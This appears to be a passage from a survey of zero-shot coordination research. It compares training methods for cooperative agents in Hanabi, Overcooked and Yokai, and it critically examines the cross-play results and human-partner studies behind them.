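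In their Hanabi benchmark, Nekoei and colleagues measure regret against the maximum score of 25. They could also have used the partner's self-play score or the score of the best response to that partner. When each learner's regret is a plain average over the same partners, changing the bound shifts every learner's regret by the same amount, so it cannot change their ranking.

The evaluation requires partners to be both strong and varied. Partner j's strength is C*_j/25, and a set's diversity is 1 minus its average cross-play score divided by 25. The evaluation used three sets of five partners, with diversities of 0.48, 0.62 and 0.78. The partners stayed fixed while the learners updated their networks.

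All the learners needed a very large number of games to adapt. An off-belief agent took hundreds of thousands to millions with a partner trained another way. With the most varied partners, independent Q-learning and off-belief learning started at about the same level. Independent Q-learning was ahead after 20,000 games, but off-belief learning was ahead after 200,000. The comparison used only one randomly chosen agent per method as the learner, so it is weak evidence about the methods in general. It does show that an agent can play excellently with partners trained the same way, yet adapt to partners trained differently no faster than a much simpler agent.

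No person would play 20,000 games to get used to a partner. The agents with memory described earlier adapt within one game, without changing their networks. Adaptation regret could also measure how well they adapt.

### Unfamiliar states or conflicting conventions

Agents can score poorly in cross-play because their conventions conflict, or because one of them reaches a harmless situation that the other has never seen. *OvercookedV2* illustrates the second cause with a variant of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice presses any of N buttons to light one of 2N bulbs. Bob can always identify the animal by whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so he and Alice don't need to agree on a convention. But a Bob trained by self-play learns only the bulbs that his own Alice lights, and guesses badly when a new partner presses another button. A Bob trained with a random Alice gets a perfect score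 with every partner.

The researchers then tested how much of the trouble in the original Overcooked comes from this cause. They had ten agents play with each other, saved every tenth state, and started later training games from randomly chosen saved states. They repeated the process ten times during training. Each agent still practised only with itself, so it never had to cooperate with a partner that used a different strategy.

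| Kitchen | Standard: self-play / cross-play | With saved states: self-play / cross-play | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 | – |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 | – |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 | 40% |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 | 87% |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 | 58% |

In two kitchens, there was no problem to solve. In the other three, cross-play scores improved greatly without any training on coordination, which is strong evidence that unfamiliar states cause much of the difficulty. The paper's conclusion that unfamiliar states explain most of the gap between self-play and cross-play is too strong for Coordination Ring, where a 71-point gap remains. Cross-play scores more than doubled there, but the gap stayed wide because self-play scores also rose. The remaining gap may reflect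 a real conflict between partners, such as which way to go round the ring.

The ten runs share saved states, so they are not fully independent. The procedure is therefore more useful for diagnosing a test game than for preparing an agent for partners it has never met.

In the new version of the game, cooks have to communicate because each sees only part of the kitchen, the recipe changes at random, and a sign showing the recipe is visible only from nearby. Wrong deliveries can lose points. There are three types of kitchen, each in two sizes. In the grounded type, a cook can accept a penalty to press a button that reveals the recipe to its partner. In the test-time type, there is no button, so the cooks have to work out a code by seeing which deliveries succeed. In the demonstration type, the partner must infer the recipe from what the informed cook puts in the pot.

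The table shows cross-play scores. With their own partners, self-play agents scored between about 145 and 194.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Self-play with saved states | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, small | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-time, small | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-time, large | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demonstration, small | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
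| Demonstration, large | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Saved states no longer come close to solving the problem, except in the small demonstration kitchen, where they reduce the gap from 138 points to 54. Fictitious co-play has the highest average score in the four grounded and test-time kitchens, but its results vary widely between pairs and it does badly in the demonstration kitchens. The researchers used a small population for it, so a larger one might do better. The test-time kitchens are the hardest in principle, because no fixed code can work with every stranger.

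### Yokai and the saturation of Hanabi

Hanabi has become a less useful test because agents trained with a large entropy bonus score close to the ceiling in cross-play with agents trained by the same algorithm from different seeds. Lucas and Allen reported scores far below the ceiling when agents from different algorithms played together, so harder partners could make Hanabi a useful test again.

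Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, instead used a different game, Yokai, in which players move face-down cards around a table until each colour forms one connected group. On a turn, a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one, and then either reveals a hint card or places an already revealed hint on a card in the layout. A hint can show several colours, doesn't have to be true, and locks the card beneath it.

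A player can also end the game at the start of a turn. If the colours are correctly grouped, the team earns 5 points for each hint card still face down, 2 for each revealed but unused hint, and 1 for each correct hint, and loses 1 for each wrong hint. In the small version, with two players, nine cards and four hints, the maximum is 20 points, but a team that uses every hint correctly earns only 4. A good score therefore requires stopping early, which is safe only if the player has understood what the partner's moves reveal about the cards.

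The researchers trained twelve agents per method and let each agent see the colours of all the cards it had already looked at, so that it did not have to remember them.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Early endings that won, in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learning method | 7.5 | 1.6 | 50% |
| High entropy bonus | 7.5 | 4.1 | 69% |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 83% |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 78% |
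| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 75% |

In Hanabi, the entropy bonus did best, followed by off-belief learning and then other-play. In Yokai, other-play came first, the entropy bonus second and off-belief learning last. The reversal in order between other-play and off-belief learning is well supported, but other-play led the entropy bonus by only 0.7 points, and the entropy bonus's average has a standard error of 0.8. Five people averaged 5.7 points over 25 games without the memory aid, which the researchers offer only as a rough guide.

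Other-play's result depended on which symmetries the designers included. Agents scored 2.1 points in cross-play when training shuffled only the colours, and 4.8 when it only rotated the table, the same as when it did both. With colour shuffling alone, agents could still rely on habits such as gathering cards on a particular side.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the card colours from the agents' internal memory. The classifiers were less accurate when the agents played with new partners, so at least some of the drop in score came with less accurate information about the cards in the agents' memory. Either conflicting conventions or unfamiliar states could cause this, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

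Yokai is still a useful test in only a few settings. With three players, the standard method fell from 7.8 points in self-play to 0.2 in cross-play. With four players or sixteen cards, agents scored close to zero even with the partners they trained with. Without the memory aid, other-play agents learned almost nothing in the small game. Cross-play is a poor measure of coordination when the agents cannot play the game at all, so Ruhdorfer and colleagues recommend the nine-card version with the memory aid for now.

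## Tests with human partners

Games between programs take few resources to run, so researchers use them to compare training methods and then test only a few finished agents with people. This works if the methods rank in the same order with people as with simulated partners.

### Other-play in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an agent trained by other-play and one with an agent trained by self-play. The order varied, and they were told nothing about either agent. Some deals in Hanabi are much harder than others, so two people played each deck, one with each agent.

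The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent (standard error 1.23) and 9.15 with the self-play agent (standard error 1.18). Over the 20 decks, the other-play agent's team did better on 15, tied on 2 and did worse on 3. If the agents were equally good, 15 or more wins in the 18 untied comparisons would happen 0.4% of the time.

These averages include the points of teams that lost their third life, which happened in 9 of the 20 games with the other-play agent and 17 of the 20 with the self-play agent. Those games score 0 under the published rules, so the self-play agent's average could have been at most 3.75, even if its other three games had all earned the maximum of 25 points.

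Cross-play had predicted which agent would do better with people, but not by how much. In somewhat different cross-play tests, the self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points and the other-play method 22.07, a difference of about one point. With people, the difference was 6.6 points. The test with people also used only one network per method, so it is better evidence about these two agents than about the methods that produced them.

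### Scores and preferences in Overcooked

Strouse and colleagues tested fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with self-play partners saved at several levels of skill. They recruited 114 people online. After a short tutorial, each person played 20 one-minute games with agents from every training method, with the kitchens and agents in random order. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly.

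Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups on average, and did at least as well as the other teams in each kitchen. Removing the half-trained partners from training made the agent significantly worse with people, as it had with simulated partners. Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to every alternative, including one trained with a model of human play.

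People's preferences did not always match the scores. They clearly preferred agents trained with the human model to agents from a jointly trained population, although both delivered about the same number of soups. In the recordings, the fictitious co-play agent showed two behaviours that people may have liked. It moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which probably means it got stuck behind its partner less often. One participant complained of partners who got "stuck" until the participant moved away. The fictitious co-play agent also used two pots almost equally, as people did, while other agents strongly favoured one.

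Li and colleagues ran a similar test of COLE, which gives an agent extra practice with partners that cooperate badly. They recruited 148 university students and discarded 18 questionnaires that were incomplete or had zero for every answer. Of the remaining 130 participants, 70 had never played the video game. Each participant played a one-minute game in each of the five kitchens with COLE and another with one of four alternatives, which the program picked at random. The order within each pair of games was random, and participants could tell the agents apart only by the colour of their hats.

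After the last game, the participants compared their two partners on a seven-star scale. The table shows the averages, where 1 is the strongest preference for COLE and 0.5 is no preference.

| Question | Self-play | Population-based | Fictitious co-play | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cooperated more fluently? | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Which did you prefer? | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
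| Which did you understand better? | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Li and colleagues interpret a value above 0.8 as a belief that COLE has over an 80% chance of outperforming the other agent, but an average of star ratings isn't a probability. If they rescaled the stars evenly, 0.68 corresponds to 5.1 stars, where 4 means no preference and 5 a weak preference for COLE. Each column also comes from only about 32 people, and the table gives no margins of error, so COLE's lead over maximum entropy training is uncertain. The ratings aren't independent of the scores either. Participants earned a bonus of 5 yuan in each kitchen where they reached a target score, and they may have preferred the partner who helped them get it.

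COLE had the highest scores and ratings in the Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages kitchens. In Cramped Room, every method except self-play did about equally well. COLE had come first in all five kitchens with the human proxy, so most, but not all, of its advantage carried over to people.

State blocking trains an agent with partners that have learned to avoid certain situations. To test it, Kang and colleagues had 40 people play one-minute games. They hid the names of the methods, balanced the order of play, and used agents from five training runs per method so that the result depended less on one lucky network. State blocking came first in all five kitchens, both with human proxies and with people. Participants also rated its coordination the smoothest.

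Its teams also had the fewest collisions per soup delivered, but this measure depends partly on the score. If two teams each have six collisions, a team that delivers three soups has two collisions per soup, while one that delivers six has only one.

### When the person does the adapting

The exception to COLE's success was Coordination Ring, where maximum entropy training did slightly better with people. Li and colleagues found from the recordings that the maximum entropy agent always went round the ring counterclockwise. People noticed this and planned their own routes to suit it. COLE changed its route according to the situation, which made it harder to predict and led to more conflicts.

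Li and colleagues argue that participants overrated the maximum entropy agent, mistaking a fixed habit for good teamwork, and note that its performance dropped with partners that lack human intelligence. But a person's ability to learn an agent's habits contributes to the team's performance, so an agent that is easy to anticipate can be a good partner even if it never adjusts.

A simplified version of the ring shows how the type of partner can reverse a ranking of agents. Suppose two cooks start in opposite directions and collide, and a person always turns round after a collision. A rigid agent, which never turns round, collides with this person once. A flexible agent turns round after half of its collisions, and whenever both turn round they collide again, so this pair averages two collisions. With a scripted partner that never turns round, the flexible agent still averages two collisions,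 but the rigid agent keeps colliding for the rest of the game.

Predictability and adaptability are therefore different strengths. A test with frozen partners rewards only adaptability, because those partners cannot learn to anticipate the agent. People can, so a test with them rewards both strengths, and you can't tell from the score which of them helped.

### Points without teamwork

A good score can also hide the fact that one partner did most of the work. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, propose counting how often each player makes use of what the other has done. They describe the game in STRIPS, a planning language in which every action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the first supplies what the second needs:

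add(aⱼ) ⊆ pre(aᵢ)

Here add(aⱼ) is the set of facts that player j's action makes true, and pre(aᵢ) is the set of facts that player i's later action requires. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the two actions form an interdependent pair. The pair counts as constructive if it meets two conditions:

- The object contributes to the goal, for example by ending up in a soup.
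- The object doesn't go back and forth. The giver must not get it back later in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before.

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot study. The students played with agents from four methods in Forced Coordination, which requires cooperation, and in Counter Circuit, which doesn't. The table shows the average score, the number of constructive pairs, and the share of the person's offers, such as an onion left on the counter, that the agent did not take up.

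| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive pairs | Offers ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive pairs | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| Maximum entropy | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious co-play | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

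The correlation between score and constructive pairs was 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score reflects teamwork reasonably well when a task requires cooperation, but poorly when cooperation is optional.

In Forced Coordination, the correlation between handovers and score is high largely because each soup requires a fixed number of handovers. Three onions and a dish have to cross the counter, so a 20-point soup takes four handovers, or one for every 5 points. All four averages in the table are close to this ratio. Counting handovers in this layout therefore adds very little information beyond the score.

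In Counter Circuit the count adds some information, but it covers only one kind of teamwork. Two cooks who each look after a pot and keep out of each other's way would score zero, even if they had divided the work well. The figures for ignored offers are also uncertain, because a person may put an onion down just to free their hands.

A test with a scripted partner avoids the second problem. In Counter Circuit, the scripted partner only put onions on the counter for the agent to use. COLE ignored 89% of these offers and formed 0.6 constructive pairs per game. It would have formed about 4.4 if it had followed the plan. The agents trained by fictitious co-play and hidden-utility self-play ignored every offer and scored no points, even though they could have made soup without help. These results are much stronger evidence of a failure to adapt than the low counts with people.

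Some details changed between versions of the study. The preprint by Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) gives 8.0 constructive pairs for the best team of a person and COLE in Counter Circuit, while the published version gives 3.79. Both versions give that team a score of 120. The figures in the table above are the same in both versions.

Biswas and colleagues also tried adding a bonus for constructive pairs to the training reward of three of the methods. The agents formed more of these pairs as training went on, but their scores stayed about the same, so the extra handovers didn't lead to more soup. These training runs didn't test whether people would find such agents better partners.

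### How well simulated partners predict results with people

ZSC-Eval, the test that generates partners with varied preferences, includes a check of its rankings against results with people. Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods in two kitchens by their results with people, then with three kinds of simulated partner. The table gives the rank correlation with the human results, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The figures without self-play are calculated from the published ranks.

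| Simulated partners | Coordination Ring | Without self-play | Counter Circuit | Without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval's pool | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

Self-play ranked last with every kind of partner, including people, which inflates all the correlations with the human ranking. Among the other four methods, the human proxy did little to predict the human ranking in Counter Circuit, and the self-play partners nearly reversed it. ZSC-Eval's pool matched the human ranking best, but its advantage over the human proxy comes from the order of a few methods in one kitchen.

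Results from other human studies of the same kitchen don't match this ranking. In ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues tested agents with people in Counter Circuit and ranked hidden-utility self-play first, fictitious co-play second, maximum entropy training third and COLE fourth. Biswas and colleagues found nearly the opposite order, with COLE first, and Li and colleagues also found COLE ahead of the methods they tested. The version of COLE in ZSC-Eval lacked the Shapley solver, which may explain part of its low rank but doesn't explain why fictitious co-play came second in one study and last in another. Differences in the trained networks, participants or game length could all contribute.

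Biswas and colleagues used ZSC-Eval's partners as models of human behaviour, so their results provide a second check of those partners. With these partners in Counter Circuit, hidden-utility self-play scored 160, maximum entropy training 140, and COLE and fictitious co-play 100 each. With people, COLE ranked first and hidden-utility self-play third. The perfect correlation that Wang and colleagues found in this kitchen evidently does not hold for every set of agents and participants.

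Human proxies are weak in a different way, because they often learn from very little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games of 1,200 steps in each kitchen and trained their proxy on half of the data, which is about ten minutes of play per kitchen at the speed of their human study. So little data covers few of the situations that an unfamiliar agent creates, and a network trained on it cannot represent much of the variety among people.

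In 2025, Tin Dizdarević and co-authors introduced the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge to provide better proxies for human partners in Hanabi. They trained the proxies on a large collection of human games and keep them on a server so that nobody can train an agent with them. Designers may use only a much smaller public set of 3,079 games, which favors methods that need little human data. The challenge covers two- and three-player games.

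More data and restricted access make the comparison fairer, since every agent plays with the same hidden partners. But a proxy whose network stays fixed doesn't adapt to an agent over several games, as a person does. Its scores could therefore understate how well a rigid but predictable agent would play with people, as the human proxy's scores in Coordination Ring apparently did.

### Is it zero-shot for the person?

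In these experiments, "zero-shot" describes only the agents. Their networks had not trained with the participants and did not change during the session, but the participants were learning throughout.

Li and colleagues' participants played a practice game with an agent that imitated human play, then five games with the agent in each hat colour. Although each kitchen had its own network, people could carry over what they had learned about an agent's general style, so by the last kitchen neither partner was completely unfamiliar. Strouse and colleagues' participants played 20 games with agents from a few methods, so they also met each kind of agent several times.

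Random ordering keeps this learning from consistently favouring one method, but later games are still not first meetings. An agent that is confusing at first and easy to work with by the fourth game could have the same average as one that is equally good throughout. The first agent might be acceptable in a household robot, but it would not be in a car that encounters each driver only once.

Hu and colleagues came closest to testing a true first meeting, since each person played only one game with each agent. Players could still learn from their partner's hints during that game. The players also brought habits from earlier games of Hanabi, whereas most participants in the studies by Li and colleagues and by Biswas and colleagues were new to Overcooked. Beginners have to learn the controls, the kitchen and how their partner plays all at once, so a low score may have little to do with coordination.

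One-minute games add to this difficulty. They leave an agent little time to work out what kind of partner it has, which puts agents that adapt during play at a disadvantage. A single blockage can also take up a large part of the game, as it did for COLE's version without self-play, and the score changes considerably depending on whether one delivery comes just before or just after time runs out.

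The participants were mostly students, online volunteers or hobby players, and had little at stake beyond a small payment. The results are reasonable evidence about casual players of these two games, but weak evidence about experienced teams, such as kitchen staff or pilots, who have shared conventions and expect a new partner to know them.

Researchers could report each person's first game with an agent separately, then show how the score changes over later games. This would separate how well the agent plays with a new partner from how much that partner learns about it, without recruiting more people. A rigid agent that people quickly learn to anticipate would have low scores at first that rise over later games, while an adaptable one should score well from the first game.
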